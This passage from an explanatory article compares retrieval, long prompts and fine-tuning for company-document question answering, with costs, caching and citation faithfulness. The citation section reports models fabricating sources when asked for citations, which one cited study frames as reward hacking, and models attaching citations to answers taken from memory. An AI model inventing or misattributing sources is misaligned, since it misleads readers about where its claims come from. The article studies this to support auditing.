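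A smaller experiment, with GPT-5.4 nano and 100 of the questions, suggests why file tools help. With file tools, the model retrieved an average of 28.0% of the relevant documents, compared with 56.7% with embedding search, but it answered 73% of the questions instead of 45%. After finding one useful document, the model could search it for a name or date that led to the next clue. It still answered 61% when Li and colleagues restricted it to grep and opening files.

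File tools work less well in larger collections. When Li and colleagues added unrelated documents to bring the total to 200,000, accuracy dropped by 13.6 percentage points, and the average number of tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of 100 searches reached the maximum number of calls. An index narrows a large collection much faster, so one sensible approach is to start with an index and then use file tools on the documents it finds.

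The software around the model can matter as much as the search method. Sen and colleagues compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten pairings of a model with an agent program. When results went straight into the context window, grep did better in all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When the software saved results to a file that the model had to open, embedding search did better in five. This change alone cut GPT-5.4's accuracy with grep from 93.1% to 55.2%. One of the agent programs began every question with 15 results from embedding search, so its grep scores partly reflect both methods.

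Each command and its output also take up space in the context window. After dozens of searches, the model is reading a long prompt that it has assembled itself. To save space, Li and colleagues' software shortened long outputs and cleared old ones. Their best policy raised accuracy from 72% to 77%, a difference of only five answers on 100 questions.

### How a model reads a long prompt

In long-context prompting, any selection takes place inside the network, through attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token t with the key of every token up to and including t and turns the results into weights:

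aₜⱼ = exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √h) / ∑ᵢ≤ₜ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √h),

where h is the length of each list. Token t then receives ∑ⱼ aₜⱼvⱼ, a mixture of the values in which tokens with well-matching keys count most. Attention thus uses dot products, as embedding search does, but it compares individual tokens and repeats the comparison in every layer, so it can pick up detail that a single embedding loses. Because the weights add up to one, many slightly relevant tokens can together draw weight away from the one that matters.

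Each layer runs several copies of this mechanism, called attention heads, in parallel. For a prompt of N tokens, each head makes N(N + 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 500 billion for a million tokens. Ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

#### The memory that keys and values take up

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so adding text at the end of a prompt doesn't change the keys and values already computed. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache while the model writes its answer. The size per token is

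2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2-byte numbers, this gives

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

The cache takes up about 80,000 times as much space as the text, assuming about four characters per token. For a million tokens, it needs about 328 gigabytes. The Nvidia H200 chips that Wikum and colleagues used have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so the cache alone would fill more than two of them, without counting the model's weights. Ten retrieved passages of 500 tokens each would need only 1.6 gigabytes.

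The model reuses these keys and values for every token it writes, so a long prompt slows the writing of the answer as well as the initial reading. Developers can shrink the cache in several ways. One common way, which the model in this example may already use, is to have several query heads share each key-value head. Another is to let some layers attend only to recent text.

#### Prompt caching

With prompt caching, the provider keeps the keys and values after the answer, instead of discarding them and having to process the whole folder again for a second question about it. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the software loads the stored keys and values for those tokens and processes only the rest.

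The match has to start at the first token because the keys and values at each position depend on all the text before it. An application that puts today's date at the top of the prompt can't use yesterday's cache. One that puts the finance folder first and the question last can reuse the cache for every question about the folder. Retrieval usually benefits less, since each question brings in different passages.

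Prompt caching avoids most of the computation needed to process the documents again, but it does not shorten the prompt. The keys and values still take up memory, and the model still attends to all the tokens, so caching does not improve accuracy. Providers usually keep a cache for minutes or hours, and a cache shared by several users can reveal information about their prompts.

### How accuracy changes with length, position and distracting text

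Early long-context models used information at the beginning and end of a prompt better than information in the middle, as Liu, Lin and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Models have improved greatly since then, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, the standard long-context test, as largely solved by leading models. Position still matters, though. *General Decision Models* (2026) used texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and grouped questions by the location of the sentence needed to answer them. All three models in the study, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle.

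Many older tests were easy partly because the question and the relevant sentence shared words. NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removes most of this overlap. The answer to "Which character has been to Helsinki?" might be in a sentence that names a museum but not the city, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 94.7% with 250 tokens of text to 45.6% with 32,000, although its window held 200,000. That model is now old, but *General Decision Models* found that its three models also lost accuracy as prompts grew, including on a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa.

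Irrelevant text does more harm when it resembles the answer. *Context Rot*, a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber of the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on prompts that contained the right sentence along with similar but wrong ones. One wrong sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. A company's finance folder is likely to contain many such sentences, including in old drafts of the Heron memo and budgets for similar projects.

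How accurately the models of 2026 use a long prompt depends heavily on the task. OOLONG-synth tests whether models can combine information about many items scattered through a text. GPT-5.4 has a window of a million tokens, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* found that its accuracy on this test began to decline at about 40,000. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and others on prompts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier tasks, but all got much worse as the tasks became harder. Finding one fact in a long prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare many.

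*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest results, covering 26 models and prompts from 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, the overall score for lengths up to a million tokens was 24.3% lower than that for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 lost the most, 60.5%. These figures understate the effect of length because one of the three parts of the overall score used the same prompts in both cases. The other two parts show larger declines for four leading models.

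| Model | Basic tasks, up to 128,000 tokens | Basic tasks, up to 1 million | Applied tasks, up to 128,000 tokens | Applied tasks, up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 | 65.3 | 53.7 |

The basic tasks involve finding, combining and reasoning about items in the prompt. The applied tasks cover question answering, learning from examples, computer code and memory of long conversations. Each score is an average over a range of lengths, weighted toward the longer ones, so accuracy at exactly a million tokens is probably lower than the scores in the table. Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any prompt that didn't fit a model's window, so the decline for models with smaller windows, including some of those lower in the ranking,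 also reflects missing text.

Within a single model, some abilities declined far less than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for picking out particular items among similar ones fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for sorting new items into categories after reading many labelled examples was still 98.3 over the full range. Looking up one project's budget among many similar budgets is closer to the first task. Models that reason step by step before answering generally lost less accuracy, but their developers also trained them differently. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but the results give an organisation good reason to try its own questions at the full length it plans to use.

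### What remains after the answer

Both methods leave records outside the model. Retrieval depends on an index, which contains the text of the passages, their embeddings and often a list of keywords. The index persists between questions, and a copy of the Heron memo can remain there after someone deletes the original file.

A retrieval system can also keep a search log of each question, the passages returned and their scores. When the model runs its own searches, the log can include every command and its output. Li and colleagues used such records to work out which documents a file-tool system and an embedding-search system had each found. The file-tool system correctly answered 176 questions that the embedding-search system got wrong. For 59 of these, the embedding search had returned every relevant document. A search log can therefore show which passages the model had available, but not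 which ones it used.

A long prompt leaves a prompt log, if the provider or the organisation keeps one, and a key-value cache for as long as prompt caching preserves it. The log holds the full text of every document in the window. It is less specific than a search log for tracing an answer, because it records that the model had the whole finance folder but not which page mattered. The cache consists of numbers that a person can't read, but it still encodes the content of the documents, since the model can answer questions from it. Retrieval also produces a prompt log and a cache, but these usually cover only a few passages.

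## Accuracy and cost compared

When the facts are new to the model, retrieval has usually been far more accurate than fine-tuning on the original documents. Long prompts have usually been more accurate than simple retrieval, provided the model is strong and the documents fit in its window. But many experiments gave one method more text or more training than the other. The cheapest method depends on the size of the collection and the number of questions.

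### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Ovadia and colleagues ran an influential early comparison in 2023 and 2024, using three models with seven billion weights each. They collected Wikipedia articles and either continued the models' pretraining on them or retrieved up to five passages from them for each question. To test knowledge of new facts, they had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the original text and another on text with ten paraphrases of each passage.

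| Model | Unaided | Fine-tuned, original text | Fine-tuned, paraphrases | Retrieval | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval also did better on familiar material. It beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons on exam questions in anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, though often by only a few points. Much of this material was already in the models' weights, so both methods had less to add. The questions about new events suited retrieval particularly well, because GPT-4 had written each from a single passage and the search only had to find that passage.

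Retrieval also beat continued pretraining on the harder questions from Yang, Song and colleagues, which require combining facts about events in 2024. Their three models scored 65–75% with retrieval, about twice their scores after continued pretraining, and even higher after supervised fine-tuning. The methods ranked in the same order on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each. The models scored 34–46% unaided, 34–45% after continued pretraining, 60–76% with retrieval and 78–87% after supervised fine-tuning.

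The high supervised scores are weak evidence that weights are a better place for facts, because the training and test questions on the 2024 events overlapped. The supervised models also had an extra output layer trained to choose among the options, while the retrieval models had only three examples in the prompt. The scores for continued pretraining, on the other hand, may be too low. Yang, Song and colleagues cut the articles into overlapping pieces of 1,000 tokens, but their general settings shortened every training sequence to 300. If that limit also applied to the articles, the models never trained on about 60% of the text.

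Fine-tuning was limited in both studies. Ten paraphrases per passage is very few compared with the thousands of synthetic texts that Tang, Wang and colleagues used to raise closed-book accuracy to the open-book level on short passages. Retrieval's large lead is therefore partly due to how little text the fine-tuned models were trained on. This probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because even the heavily trained model of Lin and colleagues did much worse on questions about company accounts than a model that had no such training but could read the accounts.

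The models in both studies date from 2023, so the exact gaps are a poor guide to current systems. Somewhat newer models show a similar pattern when training is light. On news from 2025, models scored about 50 points lower with the document adapters of Tang, Ni and colleagues than with the passages themselves.

### Retrieval against long prompts

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic comparison, used two collections of tests. The texts averaged about 7,000 words in one and 100,000 tokens in the other. Long prompts were generally more accurate than retrieval but cost much more.

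Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, tested longer texts, with 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. Models may know the plots of novels from pretraining, which would hide any difference between the methods. So the researchers had four strong models answer every question without the book and discarded any question that at least one of them got right. This and other checks removed about 90% of the original questions. Without the book, no model scored above 11.7% on the remaining questions.

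They then compared three ways of supplying the novel. Simple retrieval gave the model the three best-matching passages, each 512 tokens long. Repeated search let it make up to eight searches of the same kind. The third method put the whole novel in the prompt. These are the results for four of the models with windows of a million tokens:

| Model | Simple retrieval | Repeated search | Whole novel |
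|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |

Every model except the smallest scored clearly highest when given the whole novel. Claude Opus 4 had the highest score for repeated search, 64.8%, but most of the novels were too long for its window of 200,000 tokens. With simple retrieval, all the models scored between 43% and 53%, which suggests that the search limited them more than their reading did. Of the questions that every model had failed with simple retrieval, 72.6% were solved by at least one model using repeated search.

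The methods also gave the models very different amounts of text. Simple retrieval supplied about 1,500 tokens and eight searches supplied at most about 12,300, while half the novels were longer than 228,000. Retrieving more text might have narrowed the gap. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) found that the ranking of retrieval systems also depends on how much text they supply. Well-tuned simple retrieval could match more elaborate systems when both supplied the same number of tokens.

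The strength of the model can reverse the result. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with supplying whole documents on LaRA, a test with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. According to *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025), LaRA uses novels, financial statements and academic papers with the names changed, so that models can't rely on what they remember. Chen and colleagues graded answers from 0 to 4, and the scores below are for Qwen3 models answering without step-by-step reasoning.

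| Model size | Retrieval | Whole document |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| 4 billion | 3.08 | 2.89 |
| 8 billion | 3.13 | 2.98 |
| 30 billion | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| 235 billion | 3.32 | 3.46 |

A study of only small models would have concluded that retrieval was better. Even with the largest model, giving it the whole document produced a better answer than retrieval on only 34% of the questions.

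### Which questions suit which method

Retrieval is usually enough for a single fact stated in one place, such as Heron's budget. Chen and colleagues review earlier tests and conclude that retrieval is better for finding facts and recognising when a document has no answer, while long prompts are better for comparison and complex reasoning. They also say retrieval is better suited to loosely structured texts such as novels. Du and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least for models that handle long prompts well.

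A request to summarise a whole document gives the search nothing specific to look for, which is why *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* left out summarisation tasks without a specific query. Five retrieved passages can't represent a long report, so the model has to read all of it, at once or in parts.

Comparisons across many files are harder for retrieval because a single missing passage can make the answer wrong. For example, a model needs every project's budget to identify the largest. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested 50 questions that each drew on two to four facts from different articles in a collection of 609. When embedding search retrieved ten passages, it found at least one of those facts for 82% of the questions but all of the facts for only 19%.

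With those ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With a long prompt, they scored 86%, 82% and 78%. The comparison was uneven, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, because the long prompt always contained the right articles plus 20 others, while retrieval had to search the whole collection. The gap of 26 to 34 points therefore mainly reflects how much accuracy drops when a search fails. With retrieval, the models answered far more than 19% of the questions correctly, so they evidently didn't always need every listed fact.

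A second test gave both methods the same 11 research papers. Each question identified the paper containing its answer only by the first author's surname or a few words of the title. Retrieval supplied three paragraphs, either alone or with the title and abstract of the paper they came from. Another model scored the answers, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model | Paragraphs alone | Paragraphs with title and abstract | All 11 papers |
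|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.605 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 0.539 | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.474 | 0.566 | 0.697 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.513 | 0.474 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.487 | 0.539 | 0.658 |

Adding the title and abstract helped four of the five models, which suggests that retrieval scored lower partly because the paragraphs were separated from their source. Long prompts scored higher throughout, but the test had only 38 questions, so the gap of 0.05 for GPT-5 amounts to about two answers. Retrieval also supplied only three paragraphs, and Banerjee and colleagues did not try keyword search, rewritten queries or repeated searches. In a larger run with 200 questions and three open-weight models, long prompts still scored 0.07 to 0.24 higher.

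The benefit of supplying more passages has a limit, because retrieval eventually turns into long-context prompting. In another of their tests, answering a question required two sentences from a million-character text. The search had to return 920 passages, more than a fifth of the text, to guarantee that both were included.

### Letting the model choose

Since neither method suits every question, a system can choose between them each time. Self-Route, the method proposed in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, tries retrieval first. If the model replies that the passages don't contain the answer, the software gives it the whole document. If C_R is the cost of answering with retrieval, C_L the cost with a long prompt, and p the share of questions that need the second step, the average cost per question is

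C_R + p·C_L.

The method depends on the model detecting when the search results are incomplete. If the search finds only three of four project budgets, the model may confidently name the largest of the three, and the software will never send the full folder. The opposite error occurs when the documents don't contain the answer. The model correctly reports that the answer is missing, but the software sends the full folder anyway, which adds the cost of a long prompt.

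Pre-Route, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, makes the choice before any search. A model receives the question and the document's title, type, length and opening lines. Following written guidelines, it judges whether the relevant information is likely to be concentrated in a few passages or spread throughout. The average cost is then

C_choice + (1 − p)·C_R + p·C_L,

where C_choice is the cost of making the decision. With a large model making the decision, this was about a tenth of a cent, compared with 2.8 cents for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. A small model trained to imitate the large one's decisions cut it to less than a fiftieth of a cent.

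On LaRA, the largest Qwen3 model scored 3.47 with Pre-Route and used long prompts for 29% of the questions. With Self-Route, it scored 3.39 and used them for 41%. The Pre-Route score matched the 3.46 that the model got by always reading the whole document. However, Pre-Route chose the better option only 72% of the time, counting ties in favour of retrieval, while always choosing retrieval would have been right 66% of the time.

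Pre-Route also had an advantage on LaRA, because Chen and colleagues had refined its guidelines on other LaRA questions and told the model what type of task each question was. A company's software would have to work out the task type itself. On LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test that wasn't used to design the guidelines, Pre-Route scored higher than Self-Route with the largest Qwen3 model (49% to 46%) but lower with the 30-billion-weight model (40% to 42%). The evidence that Pre-Route lowers cost is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

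### Combining training with retrieval

Fine-tuning a model on the documents can make it less accurate than using retrieval alone, even if it still retrieves from them. In the first table above, all three models did worse with both methods than with just retrieval. Ovadia and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but one possible cause is that training on plain articles gives a model no practice in answering questions from passages.

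Training examples that include a passage, a question and an answer do give that practice. The general question-answering adapter of Tang, Ni and colleagues helped a small model on one set of two-step questions but slightly hurt a larger one. On a second set, it helped both. The model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 53.7% to 63.0%, and the one with seven billion from 67.3% to 73.0%.

Document adapters can also supplement retrieved text. With three Wikipedia passages for each question, adding those passages' adapters raised average accuracy across four datasets by about three points for each of three small models, including from 31.3% to 34.4% for the seven-billion-weight model. When the correct passages were in the prompt, the adapters raised the same model's scores on the two sets of two-step questions to 64.0% and 80.7%, well above its scores with the general adapter. For the 1.5-billion-weight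 model, the general adapter did better on one of the two sets, so some of the benefit of document adapters may come from practice at the task instead of knowledge of the documents.

Earlier studies had reported that document adapters alone could beat retrieved text. They used F1, which scores an answer by how many words it shares with the reference and penalises longer answers. In one example, a model with an adapter answered "her nose" and scored 1.0, while a model with the passage gave the same answer in a full sentence and scored 0.33. When Tang, Ni and colleagues had another model judge whether each answer was correct, adapters alone no longer had a consistent advantage. Combining adapters with retrieved text remained the most accurate method, but it requires training and storing an adapter for every passage, and the adapters work only with the model they were made for.

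### What 10,000 questions cost

Suppose the company has 500,000 tokens of documents and its employees ask 10,000 questions. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million when it reads them from a cache. OpenAI charges $10 for GPT-6 Astra and $1 for cached tokens, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page doubles these rates for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. Sending the full collection to Claude Fable 5.2 every time would therefore cost

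10,000 × 500,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $40,000.

The table gives the cost of input for each method, assuming that retrieval supplies 5,000 tokens per question and that the cache never expires.

| Method | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Full prompt, cached | About $1,000 | About $10,000 |
| Retrieval | $400 | $500 |
| Fine-tuned model, at the same token prices | Under $10, plus training | Under $10, plus training |

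Answers of 500 tokens each would add $200 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $250 to $375 for GPT-6 Astra. Retrieval also costs money to create and run the index.

Retrieval is the cheapest method that needs no training, but on Claude Fable 5.2 caching costs only six cents more per question. A modest gain in accuracy could justify that. Caching becomes cheaper than retrieval if the collection is small enough. The costs are equal when

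N × $0.20 = 5,000 × $8,

which gives N = 200,000 tokens. On GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives 50,000. The order also reverses if retrieval supplies more text. For the 500,000-token collection on Claude Fable 5.2, caching is cheaper once each question needs more than 12,500 tokens of passages, which a model that searches repeatedly can easily exceed.

These figures apply only if the questions arrive close together. Anthropic's longer-lasting cache is valid for an hour, and writing the collection to it costs $8. If the company spread its questions over 200 working hours and rewrote the cache each hour, the total would rise to about $2,600. If every question arrived after the previous cache had expired, the company would pay $80,000, twice the cost of not caching.

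Caching also affects whether routing saves money. If software sent 29% of the questions to an uncached full prompt and used retrieval for the rest, the input would cost about $11,900, nearly 12 times as much as using a cached full prompt for every question. With a cache, the same routing would cost less than $600, provided the questions arrived close together.

The cost of a fine-tuned model is mostly fixed. Anthropic's price list doesn't include fine-tuning, so the company would probably have to train and host an open-weight model. Yang, Band and colleagues used about 350 tokens of synthetic text for each token of their source, which would mean 175 million tokens for this collection. At Anthropic's half-price rates for jobs that can wait, generating that much text would cost about $44 with Claude Haiku 5.5 or $875 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, excluding input, training and hosting.

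A fine-tuned model could save at most $400 over 10,000 questions compared with retrieval on Claude Fable 5.2. The company would need about 22,000 questions just to recover the cost of the text from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Over a million questions, retrieval would cost $40,000 in input, and fine-tuning could be much cheaper if the model's closed-book answers were accurate enough. But the company would have to pay for new text and more training each time the documents changed.

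## Whether a cited document produced the answer

Many organisations choose retrieval because it comes with citations. A citation to the Heron memo suggests both that the memo supports the budget figure and that the model got the figure from the memo. A reader can open the memo to check whether it supports the figure. Even if it does, the model can have got the figure from somewhere else, and software that checks citations usually doesn't test for this.

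### Support and cause

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a document that the model received and that causally affected the statement. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from the document. The model could have produced identical text by answering from its weights and then attaching a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

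A document can also lead a model to make a statement that the document doesn't support. If the Heron memo gives €4.2 million for two years and the model reports that as the budget for one year, a search for supporting text finds nothing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that a search for causes would still lead to the misread sentence.

A reader may not care whether a well-supported claim came from the model's weights or from the cited document, but the source matters when documents disagree. If the company had fine-tuned the model on last year's Heron memo, and that memo was still in the document store, the model could answer €3.8 million from its weights and cite the memo. The citation would pass any check that the memo supports the answer, but the reader would get an outdated figure.

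Some systems can't give faithful citations because they write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. Others give the model the retrieved passages and ask it to cite them as it writes, which makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them. Without any documents, a request for citations can lead a model to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models with post-trained models, which have been further trained to follow instructions. Across 12 models, asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models.

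### Moving a citation without changing the answer

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. They gave it questions with five retrieved passages each. They then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone is no evidence for the original statement, but when the new answer repeated that statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was unrelated to the question and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

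Those rates don't control for citations that the model would have given anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, with and without the planted words, and subtracted one rate from the other. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time after planting and 100% of the time without it, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that it already cited. The high rate after planting is therefore not in itself evidence of unfaithful citation.

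Their main measure avoided this problem by using retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the claim, and by counting a citation only if the model attached it to that same claim. Planting four words in one of these passages moved the citation to it for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

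This shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. The article about the actor was still in the context window, and the model may have used it both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the planted words were in the cartoon passage, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

Training a model to search doesn't seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had about the same rate of moved citations as the original model, and the third was slightly worse, though the difference was statistically significant on only one dataset. The test could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement. But it gave every model the same five passages, and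 agents that run their own searches might cite differently.

#### How a model decides to cite

A study of the computations inside one model helps explain why citations move so easily. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that answered the question and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how far each copy changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

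score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant).

Each term is the difference between the model's raw scores for the bracket and the full stop. A result of 1 means the copied values fully restored the citation, and 0 means they had no effect.

The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and later layers used the result when they processed "Uganda" in the question. The internal values for the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss then amplified the components involved by 20%, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

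Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes. The evidence comes from one small model, mostly given a single short document, and the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer. The two processes may overlap more than the results suggest.

### Replacing a fact in the documents

A more direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a document is to change the document. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with numbers, mostly dates. They first had a model answer a question from five retrieved passages. When a value appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. They counted the claim as coming from the documents if the new answer contained the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

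They ran 800 questions on each of six models and could classify between 417 and 498 claims per model.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Document claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
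| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, although the three middle-sized ones differed little. Llama relied on memory almost twice as often as a Qwen model of similar size. The four models with more than 1.5 billion weights attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to their claims from the documents. A reader could therefore tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it had a citation.

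#### How the test affects the rate

These percentages depend on how far the false value is from the true one. The false dates in the main results were wrong by 18 to 40 years. The rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen 7B and 8.5% for Qwen 14B when the dates were 2 to 5 years off, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% when they were 120 to 200 years off. A model is right not to date the first iPhone to the 1800s, so the smallest changes probably give the fairest measure.

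In an earlier version of the test, Abbas and colleagues replaced the value in the text of each passage but not in its title. A model given a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could still read 2016 in the title, and the test would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory. Changing the titles too, and dropping questions that contained the value, cut the measured rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Anyone who runs this test on company files would have to change the value in file names, headings and summaries as well as in the text.

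In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest Qwen model reported the false value, also gave the value from memory, and warned that the source might be wrong. The other models did this six times altogether. The test was not designed for such answers, and Abbas and colleagues counted them as coming from the documents. Leaving them out would raise the Qwen model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. An answer that reveals the conflict is probably more useful to a user than one that gives only one of the values.

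The method covers only claims with a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. It measures whether the answer would change if the document changed, which is often what an organisation needs to know. It can't show whether the original answer came from the documents or the model's memory, because the two may have agreed and either could have been enough to produce it.

### Detecting unfaithful citations

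Replacing a value requires a second answer for every claim, so an automatic check that takes less computation would be useful. The standard one uses an entailment model, a program that tests whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues measured how often such checkers rated a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from a document. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect checker would score 1. Their main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three others did little better.

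They attribute this to the way models choose citations that agree with their answers. That is a good reason to expect checks of support to fail in ordinary use, when the cited document does support the claim, but it doesn't fully explain this result, because the checkers were given the edited passages. For Qwen 7B, none of the passages cited for memory claims contained the value in the answer, yet the checker rated those claims as better supported than the document claims. These checkers were evidently poor at detecting a wrong number, which is a problem even for an auditor who cares only about correctness.

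The best methods compared the model's probabilities with and without the documents, at the exact position of the disputed value. One used entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over possible next tokens:

H = −∑ p log p.

If the model is already nearly certain of a date before it reads the passages, adding them changes H very little, which suggests the answer came from memory. The change in H scored 0.79 on average, but it mainly detects whether the model could have answered without the passages. Qwen 7B could produce the value without passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. On these 220 claims, the score was only 0.65. The method also depends on being given the value to check. When it had to scan every number in the answer, its score on Qwen 7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

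#### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector gives many false alarms when most citations are faithful. Take Qwen 7B's rate of 8.2%, and suppose a detector catches 80% of memory claims and wrongly flags 20% of document claims. Out of 1,000 claims, 82 come from memory and 918 from documents. The detector flags about 66 of the first group and 184 of the second, so the share of its flags that are right is

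(0.082 × 0.80) / (0.082 × 0.80 + 0.918 × 0.20) ≈ 26%.

Nearly three out of four flags would point to a sound citation. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a memory claim is c times as bad as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + c). With 26% of flags correct, c has to be at least about 2.8. A bank checking figures in a regulatory filing might accept that many false flags, but users of an office assistant would soon learn to ignore them. When Abbas and colleagues treated both errors as equally bad, no detector they tested was worth using on the main dataset.

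### Removing passages to see what changes

Another family of methods removes parts of the prompt and measures the effect on the answer. In the simplest, called leave-one-out, software deletes one source at a time and recalculates the probability of the original answer. The score for source j is

log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x, z without j),

where x is the question, z the supplied text and y the answer. A large drop means that the source contributed a lot. This takes one extra run of the model for every source.

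ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, needs fewer runs. It deletes random sets of sentences, typically about half of them at a time, and records the probability p of the original answer in each case. It then fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

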